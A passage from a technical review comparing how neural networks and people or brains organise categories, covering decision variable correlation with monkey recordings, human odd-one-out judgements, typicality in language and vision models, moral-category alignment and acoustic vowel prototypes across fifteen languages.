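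Lee took nine networks trained on ImageNet, replaced the last layer of each with 80 outputs, one per tool, and trained it on nine of the ten photographs of each tool. The remaining photographs gave an 80-by-80 distance matrix. Lee repeated this until every photograph had served as a test image, and compared the matrices with those from two brain regions that respond strongly to tools. ResNet-50's matrices matched the brain's best and were the most consistent from one set of photographs to another. VGG19 matched photographs of the same tool about as well as ResNet-50, but its matrices were much less consistent.

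This is a within-category comparison if the category is "tool", but the networks had learned to treat each kind of tool, such as hammers or knives, as its own category. Each matrix contained one photograph of each kind, so differences between two hammers hardly affect the comparison. The last layer also had one output per kind of tool, so its distances largely reflect which tools a network tends to confuse. Lee used a single pretrained copy of each network, so the ranking may be partly due to random seeds, as Mehrer and colleagues' results suggest.

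Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, identified face-selective and scene-selective units in self-supervised networks the way neuroscientists locate such regions in people. They then compared responses to properties such as curvature, real-world size, face shape and spatial layout. The units reproduced most of the effects found in the matching brain regions. This is evidence that the networks and the brain share more than a preference for faces or scenes, although the study tested selected properties rather than the distances between individual pictures.

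### Decision variable correlation

Two systems can also agree about which members of a category look more like another category. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) measure this agreement in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. A decision variable is a number that expresses how strongly a system favours one of two answers. If the answers are car and chair, a high value might mean a clear car, a low value a clear chair, and a middle value an uncertain case.

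The computation has six steps:

1. Choose two categories.
2. Reduce each system's activation vectors to 25 dimensions with PCA. With thousands of dimensions and few images, many directions separate the categories equally well, so two similar systems could end up with unrelated ones.
3. In each system, find the direction that best separates the categories. Linear discriminant analysis does this by looking for a direction along which the prototypes are far apart and the deviations small.
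4. Calculate each image's position along this direction, which is its decision variable.
5. Correlate the two systems' decision variables over the images of the first category alone, and then over those of the second alone.
6. Repeat for every pair of categories and average all the correlations.

Step 5 keeps the difference between the categories from raising the score. If a is the direction from step 3, the decision variable of an item x = p + d is

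a·x = a·p + a·d

Within one category, a·p is the same for every image, so it has no effect on the correlation. Only the deviations along a matter.

Suppose two systems each assign a decision variable to six images. The three cars have values of 1, 2 and 3 in the first system and 3, 2 and 1 in the second, and the three chairs have −1, −2 and −3 in the first and −3, −2 and −1 in the second. Both systems classify all six images correctly. The correlation over all six is 0.71, but within each category it is −1, because the clearest image of each category in one system is the least clear in the other.

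Decision variable correlation is narrower than a comparison of within-category distances because it leaves out deviations that don't affect the choice between the two categories. Those deviations probably make up most of the variation. Changes to the prototypes can still alter the score, because they change the direction a.

Qian and colleagues correct for noise by dividing each system's neurons or units into two random halves. They compute decision variables from each half and then

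corrected correlation = r_cross / r_self

Here r_cross is the geometric mean of the four correlations between a half of one system and a half of the other. The denominator, r_self, is the geometric mean of the two systems' reliabilities, where a system's reliability is the correlation between its two halves. If all four cross-correlations are 0.36 and the reliabilities are 0.64 and 0.81, then r_self is 0.72 and the corrected correlation is 0.36 / 0.72 = 0.5.

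The correction assumes that the errors in the two halves are independent. Fluctuations that affect all of a monkey's neurons together would make the halves look too similar and leave the corrected score too low. Averaging over the 50 recorded presentations of each image reduces this problem. Networks have no such noise, so their correction accounts only for differences between the two halves of the units.

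### Monkeys and networks

Qian and colleagues used recordings from two monkeys that passively viewed 3,200 images in eight categories, such as animals, boats, faces and tables. They combined 100 neurons per monkey from IT and V4, an earlier visual area. Linear classifiers using these neurons separated pairs of categories with 94% and 92% accuracy. For the networks, they used the layer before the category scores.

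| Comparison | Decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| Monkeys with 43 networks trained on ImageNet | 0.29 |
| Monkeys with adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| Monkeys with networks trained on larger collections | 0.24 |
| Monkeys with the raw pixels of the images | 0.15 and 0.20 |
| Adversarially trained networks with each other | 0.69 |

The ImageNet networks agreed with each other about as much as the monkeys did, and networks with related designs agreed more. The networks' agreement with the monkeys was only about half as high, and on average only about 0.12 above the raw pixels' agreement with the monkeys.

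More accurate networks matched the monkeys less well. Across the 43 networks, ImageNet accuracy and agreement with the monkeys correlated at −0.70. Changing the number of dimensions or the type of correlation kept the value between −0.70 and −0.76. With a third monkey from another experiment and 15 of the networks, the correlation was −0.84. The trend therefore doesn't depend on one pair of animals, though networks with related designs are not independent evidence.

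When Qian and colleagues applied RSA at the level of categories, they found that agreement with the monkeys fell as ImageNet accuracy rose, as it had for deviations. The correlation was −0.66. This suggests that the more accurate networks also arranged the categories less like the monkeys did, though eight categories give only 28 distances.

The choice of layers and brain areas may explain some of the trend. Representations agreed more between monkeys in V4 (0.63) than in IT (0.41), so simple visual features probably contribute to the combined score. A more accurate network might discard more of these features by its last layers. Comparing several layers with V4 and IT separately would test this.

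Earlier studies had compared networks with people by error consistency, which measures whether two systems get the same images right and wrong more often than their accuracies alone would predict. These studies found that networks agreed with each other far more than people did, and hardly at all with people. Qian and colleagues give two reasons why this overstated the contrast. Error consistency, measured by Cohen's kappa, cannot be high if one system is much more accurate than the other. For a difference in accuracy of d,

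kappa ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

so the maximum is 0.31 if accuracies differ by 40 percentage points. The earlier studies also converted ImageNet labels into broader categories in a way that made many networks favour the same few answers. Trained linear classifiers reduced this shared bias and the networks' apparent agreement. On the monkey data, these classifiers gave a kappa of 0.23 between networks, 0.22 between monkeys and 0.13 between networks and monkeys, much like the pattern for decision variables.

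### Human judgements at three levels

Behavioural tests can separate the levels by controlling which images people compare. For a test called Levels, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues collected judgements from 473 people in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024). Each person saw three images at a time and chose the odd one out. A network's choice is the image outside its most similar pair. With three images, guessing would be right a third of the time.

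Coarse triplets contain images from three very different categories, class-boundary triplets contain two images from one category and one from another, and fine triplets contain three images from the same category. The ranges in the table cover networks of different designs and training methods.

| Triplets | Agreement between people | Networks before training on human judgements | Networks after |
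|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Fine | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Class boundary | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% |

Coarse judgements depend mostly on the category prototypes. The class-boundary test mainly measures whether members of the same category lie closer together than members of different categories, which is what a classifier learns. A network can do well on this test even if it arranges the categories and their members quite differently from the way people do.

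ViT-B, an image classifier, scored only 36.1% on coarse triplets, barely above chance, because its training labels distinguish dogs, fish and chairs but don't indicate that dogs are more like fish than like chairs. Nearly evenly spaced prototypes, as in neural collapse, would also give a score near chance. Networks trained without class labels also fell short, though one of them, DINOv2, had the highest coarse score before the new training, at 57.4%.

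Fine judgements depend mainly on deviations, but not entirely if the test uses inner products to measure similarity, as the study's main odd-one-out test does. For two members of the same category,

(p + d)·(p + e) = ‖p‖² + p·d + p·e + d·e

The image with the smallest deviation along the prototype tends to be the odd one out. A network could match people partly because both pick the least typical image as the odd one out, even if they don't agree on which of the other images are alike. Measuring similarity by Euclidean distance would remove the prototype from the comparison.

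The trained networks' coarse scores exceed the agreement between people, which Muttenthaler and colleagues call the noise ceiling. This is possible because they compare each person's choice with the majority choice of the others, but each network's choice with the majority itself. Suppose that in every triplet, 62% of people choose the same image. A typical person then agrees with the majority 62% of the time, but a network that always picks the most popular image scores 100%. The agreement between people is therefore a useful benchmark for how well one person predicts the group, but not an upper limit on a network's score.

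### How training changed the levels

Muttenthaler and colleagues used a method called AligNet to make networks more human-like:

1. Take SigLIP, a network trained on images and captions, and learn a linear transformation of its activations that predicts people's odd-one-out choices for 1,854 objects. These came from a collection of 4.7 million responses, and the training also used estimates of how uncertain people were.
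2. Apply this "teacher" to the ImageNet photographs and group them into broad clusters with k-means.
3. Form triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another, and use the teacher to calculate the probability that each pair is the most similar.
4. Train other networks to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The largest gains were on coarse triplets. Before training, ViT-B placed lizards near some plants and fruits, apparently because of their texture, colour or background, but afterwards it placed them near other animals. In general, images of the same basic kind moved closer together, images in the same broad category moved somewhat closer, and images in different broad categories moved apart. The training thus rearranged the prototypes and reduced some of the variation within categories.

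Fine judgements improved less. Most networks started between 46.0% and 57.7%, while DINOv1 started at 62.9%, which was also the highest score after training. The human data for the teacher contained only one image of each object, so nobody had judged which of three dogs was the odd one out. Any improvement within categories must have come indirectly, either from distinctions already present in SigLIP or from features that matter both between and within categories. Human judgements of several images of the same object would train within-category distinctions more directly.

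Training mostly helped networks that had initially scored low on class-boundary triplets. CapPa, a captioning network, had scored 70.4% before training, while the classifiers had little room to improve.

The training also made the networks' uncertainty more human-like. On coarse triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 before the training and between 0.48 and 0.51 after it. In a separate test by Muttenthaler and colleagues, when a human-aligned network disagreed with a comparison network without human-aligned training, every participant agreed more often with the human-aligned network.

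The new geometry also helped with other tasks. With one labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and image collection. This is consistent with images in the same category having moved closer together, since a single example then represents its category better.

### Separation without human data

Networks trained on human judgements can learn a more human-like geometry, but this does not explain why people have it. Demircan and colleagues tested whether the need to learn new categories quickly could produce it. They took four pretrained image networks and, without using human judgements, trained a small transformer on thousands of tasks, such as recognising fabric items or small animals. In each task, the transformer had to work out the rule from a sequence of images and feedback. The image networks' activations first passed through a learned linear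 transformation, and Demircan and colleagues compared its output with the original activations.

The transformed activations predicted people's choices better on all three kinds of Levels triplets for all four networks, except that CLIP showed no clear difference on triplets from a single category. A control network that learned the same tasks with a separate output for each, and so never had to infer the rule, usually did worse. The benefit therefore didn't come just from seeing many meaningful tasks.

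CKA with a human similarity space, derived from odd-one-out judgements, also increased for all four networks. Class separation increased for all four too, both for broad categories and for individual kinds of object. These two increases in class separation are not independent evidence. Suppose 2 units of scatter lie between broad categories, 3 between kinds within them, and 5 between images of the same kind. When separation is measured between broad categories, the last two both count as deviations.

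| | Coarse separation | Fine separation | Fine separation within broad categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2/10 = 0.20 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| Broad categories move apart (2 becomes 4) | 4/12 = 0.33 | 7/12 = 0.58 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| Kinds within them move apart (3 becomes 6) | 2/13 = 0.15 | 8/13 = 0.62 | 6/11 = 0.55 |

Both measures rise even if only the broad categories move apart. This may be much of what happened, since the clearest visible change was a sharper division between organic things, such as animals and food, and inorganic ones, such as furniture and vehicles. The last column would show whether kinds within a broad category also became more distinct.

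The CKA comparison is similarly limited. It used one image per kind of object, so it cannot show whether the arrangement of images of the same kind became more human-like. The Levels results for single-category triplets are better evidence of this.

Demircan and colleagues also predicted brain responses from the activations, using scans of three people who saw 8,740 images. The transformed activations gave better predictions than the original ones in regions that respond to objects, faces, bodies and scenes. Neither set predicted responses in early visual areas. The researchers corrected the scores for each voxel's noise ceiling, but this ceiling covers all of the voxel's variation, including differences between categories. A voxel that responds to every face and to little else could have a high ceiling and a high score even if the activations didn't predict how its response differs from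 one face to another. To test predictions within categories, an analyst could subtract each category's average from both the brain responses and the activations, refit the predictions, and recalculate the noise ceiling from the remaining variation.

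## Human categories and typicality in language models

According to Eleanor Rosch's prototype theory, people organise categories around their clearest cases, so a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. When Rosch asked people how well items represented their category, they judged an orange to be a typical fruit and a squash a less typical one. People were also quicker to confirm that an item belonged to a category if it was typical.

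A network could sort words into categories exactly as people do and still get typicality wrong, because the two depend on different parts of its representation. Category membership depends on the separation between categories, since a penguin counts as a bird if it lies closer to the bird prototype than to any other. Typicality ranks the members of one category against each other, so it depends on their deviations from the prototype. Suppose the bird prototype is at 0 on a line, the fish prototype at 10, the robin at 1 and the penguin at 3. If the robin and the penguin swap places, the bird prototype stays at 0 and both are still clearly birds, but the penguin is now the more typical one.

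### Remembered instances instead of averages

Exemplar theory offers another explanation of typicality. It holds that people compare each new case with individual birds they remember, rather than with a stored average bird. On this theory, a robin seems typical because it resembles many remembered birds.

Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, used a classic version of the theory, the generalized context model. The similarity of two items falls with the distance between them:

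similarity = exp(−c × distance)

The model adds up the new item's similarities to all the remembered members of a category. Apart from a small allowance for guessing, the probability of choosing category J is then

(total similarity to J)^γ / (sum over all categories K of (total similarity to K)^γ)

where c controls how fast similarity falls and γ how consistently people choose the most similar category.

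The two theories' predictions differ most for categories that consist of several clusters. Suppose a category has remembered members at 0, 1, 9 and 10. Its prototype is at 5, so prototype theory predicts that a new item at 5 is perfectly typical. With c = 1, however, the item's total similarity to the remembered members is only 0.05, compared with 1.21 for an item at 0.5. In a category with one compact cluster, both theories usually predict that the items in the middle are the most typical, so typicality ratings often can't be used to tell which theory is right.

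Sanders and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which accept both images and text, could supply the distances for this calculation. They had the models rate the similarity of every pair among 360 photographs of rocks, 12 from each of 30 types. They turned each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional map and used it to predict how people sorted 120 rocks into ten types. The maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout predicted people's sorting better than a map based on human similarity ratings.

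The models' ratings agreed strongly with people's when Sanders and colleagues averaged them over pairs of rock types, but only modestly for individual pairs of rocks. Noise may explain the difference, because most individual pairs had just one or two human ratings, while an average for two rock types covers 144 pairs.

### Word categories in more than 40 models

The largest comparison of typicality in language models, *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), uses data from the original psychological studies. It combines 48 items from Rosch's 1973 study, 552 from Rosch's 1975 study and 449 from a 1978 study by McCloskey and Glucksberg, for a total of 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, fruit and clothing.

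They compared these data with more than 40 models. Most were decoders, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which process text from left to right and predict the next token. Others were encoders, such as BERT, which use the context on both sides of each token. The baselines were Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector.

To find out whether the models form human-like categories, Shani and colleagues did the following:

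1. Take a vector for each word, either from the model's input layer (a static embedding) or from a hidden layer while the model reads "This is a robin." If a word has several tokens, average their vectors.
2. Group the vectors with k-means, using as many clusters as there are human categories.
3. Compare the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

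The average AMI was about 0.45 for static embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large reached 0.60 with 340 million parameters, matching or beating decoders a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe also came close to the best scores of recent models. Models therefore don't need to be large to group common nouns roughly as people do.

The figure for static embeddings is doubtful, because the paper's detailed table contains no static AMI above 0.29, and the decoders all score below 0.17. The table itself may also contain errors, because it lists negative values for normalized mutual information, which can't be negative.

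Broad categories appeared early in training, as they did in the image classifiers that Malashin and colleagues studied. Shani and colleagues followed OLMo-7B through 557,000 training steps. Its AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps and improved slowly after that.

### Weak correlations with typicality

Shani and colleagues measured the cosine between each item's vector and the vector of its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird". They calculated the rank correlation between these cosines and human ratings of typicality. The table shows the results for the two larger collections, using the input layer and the layer with the highest AMI.

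| Model | Rosch 1975, input | Rosch 1975, best AMI layer | McCloskey and Glucksberg, input | McCloskey and Glucksberg, best AMI layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.35 | same vector | 0.44 | same vector |
| GloVe | 0.33 | same vector | 0.35 | same vector |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 text encoder | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
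| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.06 |

Most correlations were below 0.2. The highest was 0.53, for CLIP's text encoders on Rosch's 1973 data, but that figure is imprecise because it comes from only 48 items. Translating the words into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian didn't improve the match.

Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but not their internal structure. They suggest a trade-off between the two, because the layers that separated the categories best usually matched typicality less well than the input layer did. Word2Vec is a counterexample to this trade-off, since it did well on both.

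### Problems with the typicality score

The correlations probably understate how well the models rank the members of a category, because Shani and colleagues seem to have pooled the items of all categories. Their tables mark correlations as significant above about 0.285 in the first collection, 0.083 in the second and 0.093 in the third. These are the thresholds for 48, 552 and 449 items, the sizes of the full collections.

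Pooling items across categories brings differences between the categories back into the score. Suppose three birds have typicality ratings of 3, 2 and 1 and cosines of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 with the word "bird". Three pieces of furniture have the same ratings, but their cosines with "furniture" are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. The model ranks the items within each category perfectly, yet the rank correlation over all six items is only 0.48. Averaging separate correlations for each category would avoid this.

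Using the category's name as the reference point is another problem. As with decision variables, only the part of an item's deviation that points along the reference vector, here the vector for the word "bird", affects the ranking within a category, though the cosine also depends on the length of the item's vector. Distance from the prototype depends on the whole deviation. Suppose the bird prototype is (4, 0), the robin is (4, 0.5), the ostrich is (4, 2) and the word "bird" is (1, 1). The robin is closer to the prototype, but its cosine with the word is 0.79, compared with 0.95 for the ostrich.

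Category names seem to lie away from their members. Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2018), in *Instantiation*, examined word vectors for 577 categories of named people, places and things, such as "scientist", which includes Marie Curie. The average cosine was 0.22 between two members of a category and 0.16 between a member and the category's name. It was 0.55 between a member and the category's average, partly because each member contributes to that average. The study used older word vectors and proper names, so the gap may differ for words like "robin" and "bird" in current models.

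Shani and colleagues also describe the score inconsistently. They refer to the category's name in the main text but to its centroid in the captions of the results tables. According to the captions, higher human scores mean less typical items. If models and people agreed about typicality, the correlations would then be negative, so Shani and colleagues presumably reversed the human scale before calculating them.

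The models also had less information than the people. Someone rating "chicken" as a bird knows which category to consider, but none of the eight prompts that Shani and colleagues tried named both the item and its category. Given "This is a chicken.", a model might represent the chicken mainly as food. Decoders have a further disadvantage if a word has several tokens, because a token's vector can't reflect the tokens after it. If a tokenizer splits "penguin" into "pen" and "guin", the vector for "pen" can't reflect the whole word, but it still enters the average. Shani and colleagues checked different prompts and averaging methods using AMI, so their checks don't show whether the typicality results depend on these choices.

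In a follow-up study, *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) calculated typicality correlations separately for each category, mainly in Gemma 3 270M, and again found a weak match. Pooling therefore can't be the full explanation, at least for a small model. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation vector as a small set of active features from a large dictionary. Researchers can often interpret these features individually, so the features might have revealed human-like structure that is hard to detect in the original vectors.

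Bolik and colleagues measured the similarity of two words as the number of active features they share divided by the number active for either word. These scores recovered the human categories no better than the original vectors did, and for most categories their correlation with typicality was close to zero. However, the scores ignore how strongly each feature is active, which may matter for a graded property like typicality. They also still compared each item with its category's name. Comparing each item with a prototype, the average of the category's other items, would test prototype theory more directly.

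### Compression and distortion

Shani and colleagues also argue that language models compress meaning too aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more nuance. They base this on a score that combines the complexity of a grouping with its distortion:

L = complexity + β × distortion

Distortion is the average squared length of the deviations. For n items in groups of size n(c),

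complexity = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n(c) log₂ n(c)

Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group provides about which item it is. It is zero when all items are in one group and reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when each item has its own group. Lower values of L indicate a better compromise.

Suppose a model places robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 6 and seal at 7, perhaps because penguins and seals appear in similar texts. With β = 1, the value that Shani and colleagues used, the scores are:

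| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 9.25 | 9.25 |
| Human categories: robin, sparrow and penguin; seal | 0.81 | 5.17 | 5.98 |
| k-means: robin and sparrow; penguin and seal | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Each item alone | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

In Shani and colleagues' data, too, the models' clusters had lower L than the human categories at every number of clusters they tried. This was almost bound to happen, because k-means searches for the grouping with the least distortion in the model's own space, while the human categories come from outside that space. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people's concepts are less compact than the model's.

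One could test this by clustering the words in one language model and scoring those clusters with another model's vectors. If those clusters also looked inefficient, the disadvantage of human categories would need no special explanation. A fairer comparison would measure the distortion of human categories in a space built from people's similarity judgements.

The score also depends on the scale of the vectors. Doubling all activations quadruples the distortion but leaves the complexity unchanged, so differences in L between models mean little unless their vectors are on the same scale.

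Weak typicality correlations aren't evidence of over-compression. Within-category deviations can be large, as they were in Qwen3-32B, but reflect something other than typicality, such as topic or style. Even very small deviations can carry information, as the classifiers trained on merged labels showed.

Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, cast doubt on the contrast between efficient models and inefficient people. They found that human-like categories can emerge in language models through the same principle that makes human categories efficient. Some advanced models instead settled on overly simple category systems, so over-compression may be a property of particular models.

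Researchers also disagree about whether compression matters for ability. Across 13 models, Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between L and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (r = −0.20). With so few models, only a correlation larger than about 0.55 in size would have been significant. *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* (Conklin et al., 2026) reports that how optimally a model compresses information predicts its performance on many benchmarks. L measures only how a few hundred nouns cluster, so it may have little to do with a model's overall compression.

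### Evidence from closed models

Shani and colleagues needed access to activations, so they couldn't include closed models such as Claude and GPT-5. The open models they studied date from early 2025 or before. Researchers can still compare closed models' answers with people's, although similar answers don't guarantee similar representations.

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared how 20 people and five language models, including GPT-4.1, rated 766 words on ten dimensions of meaning. In an RSA of the ratings, larger models were more similar to people, but model size explained only about 16% of the variation in similarity. The comparison covers all pairs of words, so agreement about broad categories could account for much of the similarity between models and people.

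*Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared the sequences of responses that people and three closed models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o) produced when retrieving concepts. People's responses were more spread out around their average than the models' responses, and people made larger jumps in meaning from one response to the next. This fits the idea that models stay closer to central cases, but the way a model selects its outputs could have the same effect even if its representations were as varied as people's.

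### Opposed moral categories

Typicality may also matter for the safety of language models. People usually recognise a harmful request even if its wording is unfamiliar, whereas models can miss it. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* that people do this by comparing new cases with the central cases of moral concepts. For example, torturing someone is a more central case of harm than making a careless remark.

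Li and colleagues tested whether the representations of 23 language models separate opposed moral categories and whether they preserve fine differences in typicality (deviations) within each category. The models often failed at both. The problem persisted in larger models and after later stages of alignment training, which teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

The failure to separate categories seems to conflict with Shani and colleagues' results, but opposed moral categories are probably harder to separate than birds and furniture. "She returned the wallet" and "She kept the wallet" have opposite moral meanings but share a topic and almost all their words. A representation organised mainly by topic would put them close together.

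Two other studies found clearer moral structure. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) projected activations onto directions derived from short moral stories and found that models separate moral concepts much as people do. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained a linear classifier for each of six moral themes, such as care/harm and loyalty/betrayal. The classifiers' directions were distinct but overlapped, with an average cosine of 0.26.

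These findings may be compatible with Li and colleagues' results. A classifier trained to detect the theme of care and harm doesn't need to distinguish caring acts from harmful ones. A linear classifier can also detect a category using weak directions that hardly affect the overall similarity of two sentences, as in Bollepally and colleagues' emotion texts.

Li and colleagues then developed representational similarity optimization, a training method that adjusts the model's representations to match how people categorise moral cases, without training it on particular responses. AligNet took a similar approach to images. Standard alignment training works on the responses, and the model can represent the cases in any way that produces them.

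Li and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same 251,334 human moral annotations:

| | Training on responses | Training on representations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated moral judgements | learned the intended judgements | improved more modestly |
| Structure of moral categories | largely unchanged | moved towards human categorisation |
| Resistance to adversarial tests | became worse | consistently improved |

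The adversarial tests presented harmful requests in forms meant to get past a model's safeguards. Training on representations helped across model sizes, benchmarks and types of attack. A model can therefore learn to state the right moral judgements without becoming safer against such attacks, and a comparison based only on stated judgements would rank the less robust method higher.

Because both methods used the same annotations, extra human data can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues interpret the result as support for the view that prototype-based categories help people adapt to new cases. However, the comparison doesn't show why the models became more robust. The benefit could come from better separation between opposed categories, better typicality within them, or simply training the hidden layers instead of the responses.

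Shuffling the typicality information within each category before training would help distinguish these explanations, because it would keep the categories the same but make the order of their members meaningless. If the models still became just as robust, typicality would not be responsible. Even if typicality did matter, exemplar theory could also explain the result, because bringing similar moral cases closer together makes it easier to match a new case with a remembered one.

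### Typicality in vision networks

Vision networks predict human typicality judgments better than chance, but they agree with people much less than people agree with each other. In *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, Inbar and Golan (2025) used an experiment in which people saw five images from one category and picked the most and least typical. They analysed 785 categories, each with one set of images and at least 30 participants.

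The study used activations from each of five vision transformers to measure how typical images are of their category under three theories of categories. In the prototype version, the most typical image is the one closest to the category's average. In the exemplar version, it is the one with the most category members nearby. In the third version, a linear classifier scores the images, so an image is more typical the further it lies in the direction that identifies its category. This favours extreme examples over average ones.

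The best of the 15 combinations used prototypes and a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. It predicted both choices correctly 15.3% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing among the 20 possible pairs of choices and 32.75% for predicting one person's choices from everyone else's. Its accuracy was therefore a little over a third of the way from chance to human agreement.

Its lead over the other combinations wasn't consistently significant, so the experiment doesn't settle whether people rely on prototypes or exemplars. The linear classifiers were the most accurate at naming the categories but no better at predicting typicality. In simulations, Inbar and Golan found that all 15 combinations made distinguishable predictions, which suggests that more human judgements could separate the theories. Several sets of images per category would also let researchers fit the weight of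 each feature to people's judgements and test the result on new images. With only one set per category, fitting the weights didn't improve predictions on new data.

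## Vowel categories in fifteen languages

Most of the comparisons so far lacked an independent standard for how the categories should be arranged. If two sets of categories led to different conclusions, researchers had no evidence from outside the networks to decide which was right. Vowels have such a standard because researchers can measure their acoustic differences from recordings. Khaous and Wisniewski used this standard to test how much a prototype comparison depends on the analyst's choice of categories.

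### Formants and the vowel plane

The mouth and throat amplify some frequencies of the voice more than others, and phoneticians call the resulting peaks formants. The lowest, F1, rises as the speaker lowers the tongue. The next, F2, rises as the tongue moves forward. Typical F1 and F2 values for a man's voice are 240 and 2,400 hertz for the vowel in "see", 250 and 595 for the vowel in "food", and 850 and 1,610 for the "a" in Spanish "casa".

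Plotting F1 against F2 makes each vowel a point in a plane, and these three lie near the corners of the vowel space. Phoneticians have measured vowels this way since the 1950s. The distances between the points form a dissimilarity matrix that doesn't depend on any of the networks under comparison. We can use this matrix to check a claim such as "network A captures the acoustic arrangement of vowels better than network B", although it doesn't define what a speech network ought to represent.

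### From recordings to prototypes

Khaous and Wisniewski used recordings of people reading the same sentences aloud in 15 languages, with between five vowels (Spanish) and 28 (English). They processed each language as follows:

1. Use alignment software to find and label every vowel in the recordings. Each labelled stretch of sound is an item.
2. For each network, average the activation vectors within the stretch to get the item's vector, then average the items of each vowel to get its prototype.
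3. For the reference, measure F1 and F2 for every item and take the median for each vowel. This step uses the Bark scale, which matches human hearing better than hertz, and gives both formants the same variance.
4. Calculate the distances between all pairs of vowels, using cosine distance for the network and Euclidean distance for the reference.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.

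They scored 27 representations this way. Eight came from networks trained on speech or other audio, and four came from neural codecs, which compress sound. Four involved no learning: three descriptions of the sound's spectrum and the raw values of the first four formants. Nine came from untrained networks with random weights. Two came from one image network that received pictures of the sound's spectrum at two frame rates.

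### An anchored scale

A correlation of 0.87 is hard to judge without knowing what a poor or perfect representation would score. Khaous and Wisniewski therefore defined a scale on which the untrained networks score 0% and the reference compared with itself scores 100%. The scores are medians over the 15 languages.

| Representation | Score | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| The reference itself | 0.99997 | 100% |
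| Trained speech and audio networks | 0.900 | 80% |
| Spectral features | 0.854 | 71% |
| Neural codecs | 0.842 | 68% |
| Raw formants, F1 to F4 | 0.757 | 51% |
| Untrained networks | 0.502 | 0% |
| Image network | 0.330 | −35% |

Training on audio thus gives an advantage of 0.0467 over spectral features, or 9.4% of the scale. Random error in the reference can't explain much of this, since the reference's split-half reliability was at least 0.968 in every language. But a systematic error in measuring formants would appear in both halves, so reliability wouldn't reveal it.

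The raw formants score lower than the spectral features even though they include F1 and F2, on which the reference is based. This is probably because they also include two higher formants and because cosine distance on raw frequencies differs from the Euclidean distance used in the reference. The score therefore measures how closely two sets of distances match, not how much information about vowels a representation contains.

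### Which vowels and how many

Khaous and Wisniewski tested the choice of categories by comparing the speech network HuBERT Large with a set of 40 spectral features. They drew 500 random sets of English vowels at each of several sizes and calculated the difference between the two scores for each set.

The average gap hardly depended on the number of vowels. It varied by about 0.005 between five vowels and 28, less than its standard error for sets of five. The gap depended much more on which vowels were chosen. Two random sets of five gave gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the average gap of 0.0545.

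The last column of the table estimates how often the spectral features would come out ahead, assuming that the gaps are normally distributed.

| Vowels in the set | Distances | Average gap | Standard deviation between sets | Sets with spectral features ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.055 | 0.144 | 35% |
| 7 | 21 | 0.054 | 0.082 | 26% |
| 12 | 66 | 0.059 | 0.047 | 10% |
| 15 | 105 | 0.058 | 0.037 | 6% |
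| 20 | 190 | 0.058 | 0.023 | 1% |

By this estimate, an analyst who picked five vowels at random would reach the wrong conclusion about a third of the time. Using more vowels makes a single result more reliable but doesn't affect the average. Some of the improvement comes from overlap, since two random sets of 20 of the 28 vowels share about 14, while two sets of five share about one.

Small sets also give coarse scores. With ten distances, swapping two neighbouring ranks changes the correlation by 0.012, so the gap of 0.0545 amounts to only four or five such swaps.

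Random sets may be less sensible than those an analyst would choose, so Khaous and Wisniewski kept only the sets whose vowels were spread about as widely as those of a real language. The standard deviation for five vowels fell from 0.144 to 0.113, still twice the average gap. Four measures of how a set covers the vowel plane explained only about 10% of the variation in the gap across all sizes, so an analyst can't use them to predict which sets will give unusual results.

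### Merging vowels

Analysts must also decide how finely to divide the vowels. Phoneticians disagree about whether the long and short versions of a vowel are one category or two, and whether a diphthong (a gliding vowel, as in "ride") is one vowel or a sequence. They also disagree about whether reduced vowels in unstressed syllables are separate categories and how many degrees of tongue height to distinguish.

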